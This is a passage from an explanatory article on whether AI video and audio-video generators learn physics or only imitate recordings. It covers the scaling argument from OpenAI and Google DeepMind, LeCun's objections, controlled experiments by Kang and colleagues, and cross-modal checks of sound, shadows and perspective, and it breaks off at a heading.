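# Cross-modal physical consistency as a test of AI world models

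## What AI world models produce and how one event shows in picture and sound

A video generator is an AI system that produces a short video from a written description (the prompt), a starting image, or both. A joint audio-video model also produces the soundtrack. Companies that build these systems often call them world models, meaning systems that predict how a scene will develop. The name implies that a generator that can show a glass falling off a table has learned something about how glasses fall.

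A physical event leaves several traces. A falling glass moves, casts a shadow, makes a noise when it lands, and may appear as a reflection in the window behind it. Cross-modal physical consistency is agreement among such traces of the same event. Researchers disagree about how much its presence or absence in a generated clip reveals about the system that made the clip.

### How a generator learns from recordings

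A typical video generator learns from videos and has no laws of motion programmed into it. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on the generator Sora, describes the usual procedure. A compression network reduces each training video to a much smaller set of numbers, which the software cuts into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time. In a method called diffusion, engineers add random noise to the patches and train a large neural network to recover the clean originals, with a caption of the video as a guide. OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the whole collection. To generate a video from a user's prompt, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

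The training score measures how closely the recovered patches match the recording. It contains no term for mass, gravity or the speed of sound, so the network learns physics only where that helps it predict what the camera recorded. A network that has learned a general rule of falling will predict well, but so will one that has learned how falling glasses usually look, and for common scenes their scores may be nearly the same.

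### How sound joined the picture

Early systems mostly worked in one direction, either adding sound to a finished silent video or animating a face to match recorded speech. As *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) notes, this works well when the existing video or audio can serve as a fixed timeline, but what the system generates cannot influence what it started from. For example, a model adding sound to a video cannot make a footstep in the picture land slightly later to fit the sound.

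Joint models generate picture and sound together. *Hear the World in Stereo* (2026) begins its history of the field with MM-Diffusion, which linked a sound stream and a picture stream through cross-modal attention. This operation lets each stream use the current state of the other in its calculations. Several newer models, including Ovi, LTX-2 and MOVA, keep the two-stream design.

Google and OpenAI both added sound to their commercial video generators in 2025. Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025), from April, lists video as the model's only output. In July, *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, 2025) introduced Veo 3 as Google's first video model with native audio. Google trained Veo 2 on video and images and, according to its *Veo 3 Model Card*, trained Veo 3 on captioned audio as well. In September, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced synchronized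 dialogue and sound effects. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on April 26, 2026.

By November 2026, built-in sound was a baseline expectation and standard clips ran 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). MAGI-2, which the Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released on November 24, makes 30 seconds of video with dialogue, effects, ambience and music in a single pass, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*. Some models now also produce stereo sound, including Kling AI 4.0, released in October (gen-ai.news, *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync*, 2026). Stereo lets a listener hear where a noise comes from, and that location can also disagree with the picture. According to *Hear the World in Stereo*, research on matching a moving object to the place its sound seems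 to come from has barely begun.

Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes how one such system generates sound and picture together. Separate networks compress the audio and the video, and a single process then removes noise from both. The network learns to pair a hammer blow on screen with a bang on the soundtrack because the two usually occur together in its training clips, but nothing in the design forces them to coincide.

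### Why these systems count as world models

The phrase is much older than video generators. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. In AI it acquired a technical meaning within reinforcement learning, the branch in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the definition as a probability:

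p(s′, o′, r | s, a)

Here s is the current state of the world, meaning whatever one must know to predict the future, and a is the program's action. The model gives the odds of each possible next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had learned in this way. Other communities use the term "world model" far more loosely, and Zidan and colleagues treat its exact definition as still open.

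A text-to-video generator fits the formula awkwardly because its user supplies a prompt instead of a series of actions, and it returns observations but not the underlying state. OpenAI justified the name by Sora's behavior. Sora could often keep a person in existence while they were hidden from view, leave a painter's strokes on the canvas, or leave bite marks in a burger. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong.

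World Labs, which sells a generator of explorable 3D scenes, sorts world models by what they output. Renderers output pictures for human eyes, simulators output state (shapes, positions and forces that a program can compute with), and planners output actions. It counts video generators as renderers, whose output can look beautiful without being safe to design a building from. The company has a commercial interest in favoring simulators, since its own product is its first move toward them. The distinction is still useful because it identifies what a tester lacks, which is direct access to state. With a conventional physics engine, a tester can read off the speed of a falling glass. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on world models that accept actions or other control inputs, a group closer to simulators than plain text-to-video systems are.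 Of the 163 papers that built such a model, only 6 had a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters while it runs. For almost every other system, a tester has to infer the state from the pictures and sound.

### Simulation, imitation and what a test can settle

In this dispute, faithful simulation means output that follows the causes at work in the scene, so that it changes correctly when a cause changes. Superficial imitation means output that resembles recordings of similar scenes without following those causes. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) ask much the same question, whether video models discover laws of physics or are sophisticated pixel predictors that achieve realism without understanding. Wang and colleagues lean toward the second answer, describing current world models as sampling from the visual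 patterns in their training data without solving for how a physical system evolves.

A generator could also fall between these extremes. It might handle shadows faithfully but only imitate room echo, or get both right for kitchens and neither for caves. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) accordingly grades video models at three levels: basic quality, physical persistence (whether things continue to exist and keep their properties), and causality. A clip can do well on the first two and fail on the third.

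Finding nothing wrong in one clip does not separate the two ends because, as *Thinking in Video* (2026) points out, a convincing result may reflect memorized appearances. This is the difference between necessary and sufficient tests. A test is necessary for a property if everything with the property passes it, and sufficient if only things with the property pass. For example, the items on a genuine restaurant bill add up to the total, so a bill that does not add up has something wrong with it. But a forger can also make the items add up, so passing this test does not show that a bill is genuine.

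If a clip follows from one set of physical causes, its traces in picture and sound must agree to within measurement error, so a clear disagreement shows that the model did not simulate the event faithfully. Agreement alone does not show that it did, because the model may have imitated the traces without simulating their causes. It is harder to say how much a long run of agreements, across many kinds of trace and in unfamiliar scenes, should raise one's confidence, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

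### Four channels of evidence

A channel is one kind of evidence about an event. Suppose a carpenter drives a nail into a board in a sunny yard while a camera records from ten metres away.

The sound channel covers the knock of each blow, whose pitch, loudness and timing depend on the hammer, the board and the distance. The light channel covers shadows, shading and reflections. As the hammer comes down, the shadow of its head slides along the board toward the nail. The motion and contact channel covers how things move and what happens where they touch. The hammer should stop at the nail head instead of passing through it, and the nail should sit a little deeper after each blow.

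The fourth channel, incidental detail, consists of features that nobody asked for and few people look at, such as the lettering on a van parked behind the carpenter, which should spell the same words in the last frame as in the first. Some incidental detail is sound or light, like the echo off the yard wall, but it belongs in this channel because it gets little attention. A prompt that mentions a carpenter and a hammer does not specify the van, the wall or the echo, yet the clip must contain something in their place. Google describes this part of the task as "filling in all of the underspecified aspects of the scene".

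Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, treat sight and sound as two observations of one event, which depends on the source, on what someone does to the source, and on the surroundings between source and listener. Turning up a speaker's volume knob changes the action, so the knob should move and the music should get louder. Shutting a ringing alarm clock in a foam-lined box changes the surroundings, so the clock should disappear from view and its ringing should become quiet and muffled. In their view, realism alone does not guarantee that picture and sound will change together in this way.

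### The physical relations behind the check

To get more than a general impression, a tester needs quantities related by physical laws. Sound provides three, assuming the microphone is at the camera.

Sound travels through air at room temperature at about 343 metres per second, while light arrives, for these purposes, at once. The sound of an event at distance d therefore lags the picture by

delay = d / 343 seconds.

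For the carpenter at 10 metres, the sound should lag the picture by 29 milliseconds. Film at 24 frames per second shows a new frame every 42 milliseconds, so a tester who can locate the blow only to the nearest frame will struggle to detect the lag. It reaches one full frame at about 14 metres. A firework bursting 500 metres away makes a much better test, since its bang should come nearly one and a half seconds, or 35 frames, after the flash.

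Sound also weakens with distance. Simon Fraser University's *Inverse-Square Law* gives the difference in level between two distances d1 and d2 as

difference = 20 log10(d1 / d2) decibels,

which means a drop of 6 decibels for every doubling of the distance. If the camera retreats from 10 metres to 40, the knocks should fall by 12 decibels. The comparison has to be between two moments of the same clip, because a clip on its own has no absolute loudness; that depends on the volume setting. The rule also holds only for a small source in the open, with no surfaces nearby to reflect the sound.

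Indoors, reflections take over. After a sound stops, its echoes off the walls, floor and furniture die away gradually, and acousticians measure the process by the reverberation time, RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 decibels. The physicist Wallace Clement Sabine found that it depends on the volume of the room V, in cubic metres, and its total absorption A:

RT60 = 0.161 V / A.

One square metre of absorption is equivalent to one square metre of open window, which reflects no sound. The total absorption, A, is the sum of each surface's area multiplied by the fraction of sound it absorbs. A room measuring 5 by 4.8 by 2.5 metres has a volume of 60 cubic metres. With 12 square metres of absorption, its reverberation time is 0.8 seconds. Adding heavy curtains and carpet until the absorption doubles reduces that to 0.4 seconds.

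A viewer can judge the size of a room from the picture but can only guess how much sound its surfaces absorb, so this relation catches gross errors better than small ones. A cathedral-like decay of 5 seconds in that same room would require under 2 square metres of absorption, so the walls, floor and ceiling would have to be something like bare polished stone. Even a sofa in the shot would be inconsistent with that decay. Reverberation also limits where the 6-decibel rule applies. In this room the reflected sound equals the direct sound about half a metre from the source, and farther away the level hardly falls at all.

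Real recordings can break all three relations. A lapel microphone picks up a speaker's voice from 20 centimetres away wherever the camera stands, many phones adjust their recording level automatically, and film editors routinely place an explosion's bang at the same moment as its flash. A generator trained on such footage may reproduce these effects, and its output would then be physically wrong but quite accurate as an imitation of film.

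Errors in lighting are harder to explain away. A lamp, a point on an object and that point's shadow lie on one straight line, and an ordinary lens keeps straight lines straight. Lines drawn in the image from each point's shadow through the point itself must therefore all meet at the image of the light. Two pairs of points are enough to locate the light, and each further pair tests whether the shadows are consistent. This works on bumpy or flat ground and for the sun as well as a lamp, though the meeting point often lies outside the frame. When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet beyond the shadows instead, at a point below the horizon. Shadow lengths are an easier check on level ground. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, every upright object casts a shadow 1.73 times its height, which is about 3.1 metres for a 1.8-metre carpenter and 1.7 metres for a one-metre fence post.

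Similarly, in a camera image, an object of width W at distance Z has a width of f W / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Railway tracks 1.435 metres apart, seen through a lens with f = 1,000, are 144 pixels apart at 10 metres and 14 pixels apart at 100. The gap shrinks toward zero with distance, so the rails appear to meet at a vanishing point. All edges parallel to the rails, including those of the platform, the station roof or a waiting train, share that point because its position in the image depends only on their direction. For level edges that run 30 degrees to one side of the camera's line of sight, the vanishing point is 577 pixels from the center of the image (1,000 times the tangent of 30 degrees).

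Unlike the sound relations, shadow lines and vanishing points do not require a tester to know how far away anything is or what it is made of. They also have exceptions. Wide-angle lenses bend straight lines; several lamps cast several sets of shadows, each with its own meeting point; and an overcast sky leaves no sharp shadows to draw lines from.

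## The view that video models are learning to simulate the world

Some researchers expect video generators to become simulators simply by getting better at reproducing recordings. They argue that doing this well enough eventually requires a network to work out what caused the recorded events. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made the best-known arguments for this view. Both concede that current models make physical mistakes, but they hold that the models have started to simulate the world and that more data and computing power will make them better at it.

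### Sora and the claim about scale

In its February 2024 report on Sora, OpenAI called continued scaling (training larger networks on more video with more computing power) "a promising path" toward simulators of the physical world. As evidence, it compared clips generated from the same prompts and starting noise at successive stages of training, and the later clips were markedly better.

OpenAI also listed abilities that it said had emerged in Sora with scale. People and scenery moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned. Characters kept their appearance across several shots, and actions sometimes left lasting marks, as when a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. When a caption mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora rendered the game's world and controlled the player with a simple strategy. Nobody had programmed in rules about objects or 3D space, and OpenAI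 called the abilities "purely phenomena of scale". This matters because hand-written rules could have produced the same consistency without the network learning anything from prediction.

OpenAI admitted several failures besides the shattering glass. Food did not always change when someone ate it, long clips lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere. The report gave no success rates, so readers had to judge from the clips OpenAI chose to show. The company's product page, *Sora* (2024), described the model more boldly as "a foundation for models that can understand and simulate the real world".

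OpenAI made the same case for Sora 2 in September 2025, and its best example was a missed basketball shot. Earlier generators might move the ball to the hoop in physically impossible ways to satisfy a prompt about a player shooting. In Sora 2, according to the announcement, a missed shot rebounds off the backboard. This is the right kind of evidence, because a system that models cause and effect must be able to show a miss even when the prompt favors success, but OpenAI did not report how often this happens.

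In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers attributed object permanence to the patches into which the software divides a video. The network processes all of a clip's patches together, so a patch that shows a woman emerging from behind a pillar can use information from patches that show her before she disappeared. That explains how her coat stays the same color, but it doesn't show whether the network also tracks how fast she was walking.

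### Why better prediction might require simulation

OpenAI's reports give the conclusion and examples but leave most of the reasoning implicit. Shao (2026) summarizes that reasoning in the Fortune article *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, writing that to create realistic videos, Sora "had to have some implicit understanding of how the physical world works".

The argument starts from the fact that what happens next in a recording depends on things the camera does not show directly. Suppose a clip opens with a hand letting go of a mug above a kitchen floor. At 24 frames per second, the mug lands after 11 frames (0.45 seconds) if dropped from one metre and after 15 frames (0.64 seconds) if dropped from two. Whether it bounces or breaks depends on what it is made of. A network with no estimate of the height or the material has to guess, and wrong guesses raise its training error. In diffusion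 training, these estimates matter most when the noise is heavy. When the noise is light, the mug is still visible on the floor, so the network does not need to work out when it landed.

The argument's next step is that memorizing every case, instead of learning the rules, eventually takes too much capacity. Twenty heights, 20 kinds of object, 10 floors, 10 camera positions and 10 kinds of lighting make 400,000 combinations. A network that represents each factor separately needs only 70 items, plus rules for combining them. Given enough variety and limited capacity, the network that has learned the rules should do better.

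The mathematics of diffusion adds something stronger. For a noisy clip x_t, the output with the lowest expected squared error is

D(x_t) = E[x_0 | x_t],

the average of all the clean clips x_0 that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how probable each one is. A network that got this average right at every noise level would generate clips with the same frequencies as the recordings it learned from. Its clips would then be as physically consistent as recordings are. For the kinds of scene in the training data, the argument is close to a theorem in this limit. Real networks fall short of it, and what remains to be shown is that they approach it by learning causes.

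The same reasoning applies to sound. The mug's material affects both how it breaks and how the crash sounds, so a joint audio-video model that estimates the material once can use that estimate for both the picture and the sound. If the network learns to do this, training on sound should also make its video more physically accurate.

### Veo 3 on tasks outside its training

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence for this view. The Google DeepMind team argues that video models are following the path of language models, from narrow tools to general ones that solve new tasks from an instruction alone ("zero-shot"). Three team members also worked on the study by Motamed and colleagues, which found little physical understanding in older generators, so the group was unlikely to start out optimistic.

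For each task, the researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and the model generated an eight-second clip. They made 12 clips for each of 62 exploratory tasks and judged for themselves how many succeeded. They took any success as a sign that the model has the ability, and a success rate near 100 percent as a sign that it uses the ability reliably.

| Task for Veo 3 | Successful clips out of 12 |
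|---|---|
| A person lays a vase on its side | 12 |
| A mirrored metal sphere rolls through a room | 12 |
| A glass sphere rolls through a room | 11 |
| A hand lets go of a rock in water | 10 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 |
| A hand lets go of a bottle cap in water | 7 |
| Objects fall on Earth | 6 |
| Objects fall on the Moon | 6 |
| A Bunsen burner heats a material | 3 |

Veo 3's optics are impressive. It turned the view through the glass sphere upside down and left the reflection in the metal sphere upright, as real spheres do. It did much worse with falling objects, though the success rates are rough because each task had only 12 clips. A result of 6 successes out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of about 25 to 75 percent. In one outright failure, a falling glass did not break and then righted itself on the floor, 19 months after OpenAI had admitted to trouble with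 shattering glass. Colliding objects paused at the moment of impact, and then an invisible force pushed them together.

The researchers properly scored seven further tasks, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. On small mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path within ten attempts 78 percent of the time, against 14 percent for Veo 2. When asked to line up the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number within ten attempts in up to 93 percent of cases. That is only 24 percentage points better than random guessing, which would succeed 69 percent of the time because there were one to nine animals. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

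The speed of improvement is evidence for the optimists' view. But none of the seven scored tasks tested physics, which the researchers left to existing benchmarks. All 69 tasks were also visual. Although Veo 3 generates sound, the study did not examine whether sounds such as a splash or a crash matched the picture.

### Interactive worlds, and what became of Sora

Since then developers have moved from finished clips to worlds that respond to a user. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026) describes a system that generates video and sound continuously while the user types actions such as a sword slash or a flood. The user can also set the world's "physical rules". Runway presents the system as a basis for simulating robots and for entertainment. On October 27, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest world model, with "native audio" and "advanced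 physics". Only selected testers have access so far, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds* (Gangwar, 2026).

These systems come closer than Sora did to the reinforcement-learning definition of a world model because they take actions as input. Google's Genie researchers mainly have robotics and disaster simulation in mind, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, whose headline compares today's world models with language models the year before ChatGPT. Zidan and colleagues accept much of the case, citing Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos, a family of models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, as demonstrations that large-scale pretraining can yield usable simulators.

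Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can drift over time. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a user who walks around a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. A simulator that stored the castle's state should not add one. Those who trust in scale expect drift to shrink, as earlier defects have.

OpenAI, which started the argument, has changed course. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company dropped the model and its app while cutting "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity. The title indicates that OpenAI now plans to bring Sora back. In November 2026, Shao reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its separate robotics team. A spokesperson said OpenAI's researchers had expected at the start of the year to build robotics on models like Sora, but had since found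 that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

This weakens the claim that video simulation is necessary for building machines that act in the physical world. But it is poor evidence on whether video models learn physics, because OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and could have dropped even a good simulator.

### What the view predicts for cross-modal checks

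If scaling up video models teaches them about physical causes, each larger model should produce fewer physical disagreements between picture and sound, including ones that no developer set out to fix. The delay between a distant firework's flash and its bang, the shadow of a hammer and the lettering on a parked van should all improve. The channels should also tend to improve together, because the model uses one estimate of a cause for several of them. A model that kept getting better at shadows while its room echoes stayed random would count against this view.

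Proponents of this view also give weight to a long run of passes. Suppose an imitator passes any one check 80 percent of the time and a simulator 99 percent. The imitator passes 20 checks in a row with probability 0.8^20, about 1 percent, and the simulator with probability 0.99^20, about 82 percent. The simulator is therefore about 70 times as likely to pass all 20. On these numbers, a model that passes a broad range of checks very probably does so because it simulates.

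The calculation assumes that the imitator's successes are independent, so that getting the shadow right makes it no more likely to get the sound right. This is doubtful for ordinary footage, because shadow, impact and bang occur together in thousands of training clips, and an imitator could learn them as a set. Twenty checks on familiar kitchen scenes may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Checks on combinations that are rare in recordings come closer to being independent.

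### The objection from shortcuts

A network can also predict well using a shortcut, a rule that works in the usual cases and fails when conditions change. It might learn that things dropped on tiles crash and things dropped on carpet thud, and so predict the sound correctly in most kitchens without estimating drop height or material. For some events, the shortcut fits the training data better than the correct physics does. The sound of a distant explosion reaches an observer after the flash, for example, but film editors put the two at the same moment. A network trained on films therefore lowers its error by doing the same.

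Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) grant in *WorldReasonBench* that the simulator view has become more compelling as commercial systems have improved, but argue that impressive demonstrations do not establish it. Their example is a beautifully rendered apple that leaves its branch and accelerates upward. They gave 11 generators a starting image and an instruction, then checked the clips with questions about both the outcome and the process. The best system scored 39.8 out of 100.

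Wiedemer and colleagues respond to low scores by distinguishing performance on a given prompt from underlying ability, and they treat their own results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. This does not directly address shortcuts, but the distinction has some support. When the model was asked to complete symmetrical patterns, scores for the best and worst wordings of the same request differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. A single failed clip of a falling glass is therefore weak evidence about the best the model could do.

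But the reply accounts only for failures, and the objection is about successes. The optimists' best answer to it is that Veo 3 solved many kinds of task it had not been trained to do, and it is hard to see how it could have had a separate shortcut for each. Some of the study's own results weaken this answer. Veo 3 outlined objects more accurately when the prompt asked for a green background than for a white one, and the researchers suggest this may be because green screens are widely used in video.

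Google's software also passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and the researchers think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model alone could not reliably handle the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot-navigation task. They report no such test for the physical tasks, where the rewriting model could supply the knowledge that a rock sinks.

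To separate the two explanations, a tester has to know what the model saw in training and then ask it for something outside that data. This is impossible with Veo or Sora, whose training data are secret. Bingyi Kang and colleagues did it in 2024 with small models they trained from scratch on simulated scenes, and their results favor the sceptics.

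## The view that they imitate appearances and physical checks will keep showing it

Sceptics agree that generated video has become very convincing, but they attribute this to better copying of recordings, not to any grasp of physical causes. If they are right, careful measurement should keep finding errors in generated clips, however good the clips look. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, criticised the idea behind Sora soon after its release. Nine months later, an experiment by Kang's group tested part of the dispute.

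### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that modeling the world by generating pixels was "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as analysis by synthesis, according to Landymore in *Sora Not Sorry*. Analysis by synthesis is an older, now largely abandoned approach in which a program recognizes a scene by trying to recreate its image.

LeCun's reason was uncertainty, as The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* explains. A language model picks each word or word fragment from a finite list, so it can give every candidate a probability. Even a tiny color picture of 128 by 128 pixels is 49,152 numbers, and no network can list the probability of every possible picture. LeCun (2024) went further in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture he gave at Harvard a month later, saying that generative prediction works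 only for text and other discrete data.

LeCun still holds this view. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese account of his keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, gives his example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame contains no information about either. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by then he had left Meta to build a rival kind of world model at his own company, AMI, with $1 billion in seed funding. He therefore has a commercial interest in video generators failing, just as OpenAI had one in their success.

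Part of the objection is out of date. Diffusion models remove noise in small steps, each of which narrows down the outcome until one clip is left, in which somebody either walks in or does not. They never list the probabilities of all possible pictures. The camera example also sets too high a standard for a simulator. If a visitor comes, the footsteps, the shadow and the opening door should fit together, but the simulator need not predict the visit.

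LeCun's argument that generating pixels is wasteful has held up better. Most of the pixels in a typical clip show things like wallpaper, so a generator may use much of its capacity on texture. He was also talking about world models for recognition and planning, and a beautiful clip does not show that a model is good at either.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which encodes a video in an abstract form that omits unpredictable details and makes its predictions in that form. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* describes a study led by LeCun in which the video version, V-JEPA, learned basic intuitive physics from videos. Cross-modal checks cannot be used to compare V-JEPA with a generator, because V-JEPA produces no picture or sound to check.

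LeCun's argument gives a reason to expect generators to get physics wrong, but it does not show that they do. Showing that required controlling a generator's training data.

### A generator trained in a world with known laws

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models similar in design to Sora on silent clips of colored shapes. They made the clips with a simple two-dimensional physics simulator, so they knew everything that happened in them. The network that compresses the video was the only part trained on other footage, and the team checked that it preserved the motion accurately.

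The first experiments used clips of a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls in a perfectly elastic collision, and a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest. Software then located the balls in the generated frames, calculated their velocities and compared them with the simulator's.

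The researchers distinguished three kinds of generalization. In-distribution tests use new clips of objects whose sizes and speeds fall within the training range. Out-of-distribution tests go outside that range. For example, the training balls moved at 1 to 4 units per second, and the test balls at less than 0.8 or more than 4.5. Combinatorial tests combine familiar objects in ways that were not in the training data.

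As OpenAI would have predicted, scaling reduced errors on in-distribution tests. For steady motion, the velocity error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model, trained on 30,000 clips, to 0.012 for a model about 14 times larger, trained on 3 million. The simulator's own clips, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so there was almost no room left to improve.

Outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, more than 35 times its error inside that range. Extra data did not reliably help. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A still larger model did no better on steady motion.

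The combinatorial tests used a busier simulated world called PHYRE, in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. The researchers held back ten combinations and asked ten people to judge whether the model's generated clips of those combinations obeyed physics.

| Combinations in training | Clips that looked wrong, familiar combinations | Clips that looked wrong, new combinations |
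|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24 percent of the new ones wrong, so model size mattered too. This supports those who trust in scale, but even with 60 of the 70 combinations in training, the large model went wrong five times as often on the remaining ten as on those it had trained on.

### Copying the nearest case

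The team then tested the models on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment they trained a model only on fast balls moving from left to right, then showed it slow ones. It generated balls that moved too fast. When they added mirror images of the training clips, so that some balls moved from right to left, the model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames. A model that had learned the law of inertia would have kept the ball moving at the same speed and in the same direction. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the most similar training clip.

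To find out what counts as similar, they made pairs of properties conflict. For example, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a blue ball. The model immediately turned the ball into a blue square, and it kept the color and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. When all the blue balls in training had been fast and all the red ones slow, a slow blue ball stayed blue and sped up.

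The researchers concluded from these contests that the models prioritize color first, then size, velocity and shape. Color clearly took priority over velocity, but the models favored size over velocity only slightly and usually preserved both. A control experiment with only red balls produced no drift, which supports the idea that the conflict caused the changes.

The likely cause is how training scores errors. Changing a ball's color alters nearly every pixel on its surface, while turning it into a square alters only the corners, so training penalizes an error in shape much less. To test this, the researchers swapped the square for a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels. The model then no longer always preserved color, and a red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

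The clips had no sound, but the order matters for sound. A ball's color has no effect on the noise it makes, but its velocity, one of the properties these models changed most readily, sets the timing and loudness of every impact.

### Replies from those who expect scale to help

The largest of these models had 456 million parameters and learned only from colored shapes. Wan 2.2, an open video generator, has a version with 14 billion parameters and learned from real footage. Perhaps rules emerge only with much more data and variety. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) takes this side, arguing that large video models learn physical principles just by observing huge amounts of video. It says that when Veo 3 generates a basketball bouncing downstairs, the ball respects gravity, conserves momentum and deforms realistically on impact. But this describes how the clip looks. A bouncing ball's own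 momentum reverses at every stair, so a viewer cannot tell whether momentum is conserved without measuring.

Kang and colleagues tested whether starting from a large pretrained model would help. They further trained Stable Video Diffusion, an open generator that had already learned from internet video, on their videos of steadily moving balls. Its errors were 0.051 for speeds inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, against 0.014 and 0.358 for a model they had trained from scratch. Pretraining did not help here, but this is weak evidence about current systems. Stable Video Diffusion did worse even on familiar speeds, which the researchers attributed to the large gap between internet video and simple moving shapes.

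The researchers also gave the model the starting conditions as numbers or as a written description. Neither made a difference inside the training range, and outside it the written description made the errors much larger. The project's web page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, leaves open whether the far broader knowledge of a large language model would help. This question is relevant to commercial systems like Veo, in which a language model rewrites the prompt.

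It may also be unreasonable to expect a model to know what happens outside its training range. Clips of balls moving at 1 to 4 units per second are consistent with a world where balls behave differently at 5, even though people assume the same simple rule continues. Internet video covers a wide range of speeds, sizes and materials, so most of what users ask for lies inside it. Models can also handle gaps within their training range. When the team removed blocks of speeds from the collision clips, the model still predicted collisions in the missing region accurately as long as training examples surrounded it.

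Scale can produce a lot of correct video without the model learning any laws, so the sceptics' case depends on the errors that remain. Kang and colleagues point out that real scenes vary continuously in many ways at once, which makes them much harder than text to cover with training data. They advise adding new combinations of things to the data, not just more clips. Larger models also have a mixed record on real scenes. In *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), larger versions of Wan 2.2 did better on nearly every physical law, while larger versions of Cosmos 2.5 did better on some and worse on others. Zidan and colleagues conclude that current models capture regularities that go along with physics, such as things generally falling down, without enforcing the laws. They leave open whether passively watching video can ever be enough, or whether a system has to act on the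 world to learn how it works.

### One cause behind picture and sound

Outsiders without access to a commercial generator's training data need a test that works on finished clips. Prompts complicate such a test because they often describe the expected result. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* notes that it is unclear whether a model makes an apple fall because it has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt specified it. A useful test would therefore check a consequence of the physics that prompts rarely mention. Agreement between channels such as sound and video is a candidate, since hardly anybody specifies how much quieter a ball's second bounce should be than its first.

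The argument starts from the definition of a physically coherent video in the Kang study. Let z_t be the state of the scene at frame t, meaning the positions, speeds, masses and so on. A law F says how the state changes, and a rendering function R turns each state into a picture I_t. A video is coherent if some sequence of states exists for which

z_{t+1} = z_t + δ F(z_t) and I_t = R(z_t),

where δ is the time between frames. Sound fits in easily. A second function, S, turns the same states into a soundtrack A:

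A = S(z_1, z_2, …, z_L).

In a real event, one sequence of states produces both the pictures and the soundtrack. An imitator may produce pictures that fit one possible history of the scene and a soundtrack that fits another, so that each is plausible on its own but no single history explains both. The definition requires only that some history explain both, so a model can satisfy it with a different future from the one a camera recorded.

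Better imitators require finer comparisons. Cui and colleagues list four ways in which picture and sound should match. The audible effect should follow its visible cause, the sound should start at the right moment after contact, it should come from where its source is, and the thing one hears should be the thing one sees. They fail a clip if any of these is wrong, even when the picture and the sound each seem plausible. But an imitator can learn much of this by learning which kinds of sounds go with which kinds of events. If it has linked rubber balls on wooden floors with a certain kind of thud, and visible contact with the start of a sound, it can pass all four as yes-or-no questions without having to work out how hard the ball hit the floor.

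Thozhiyoor and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the visuals alone. A generated block sliding down a ramp looked fine, but when they asked for two blocks of different mass, released together on identical ramps, the blocks reached the bottom at different times. They should have arrived together, because mass cancels out of the equation for sliding, but a viewer watching only one block could not have spotted the error.

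### A bouncing ball in numbers

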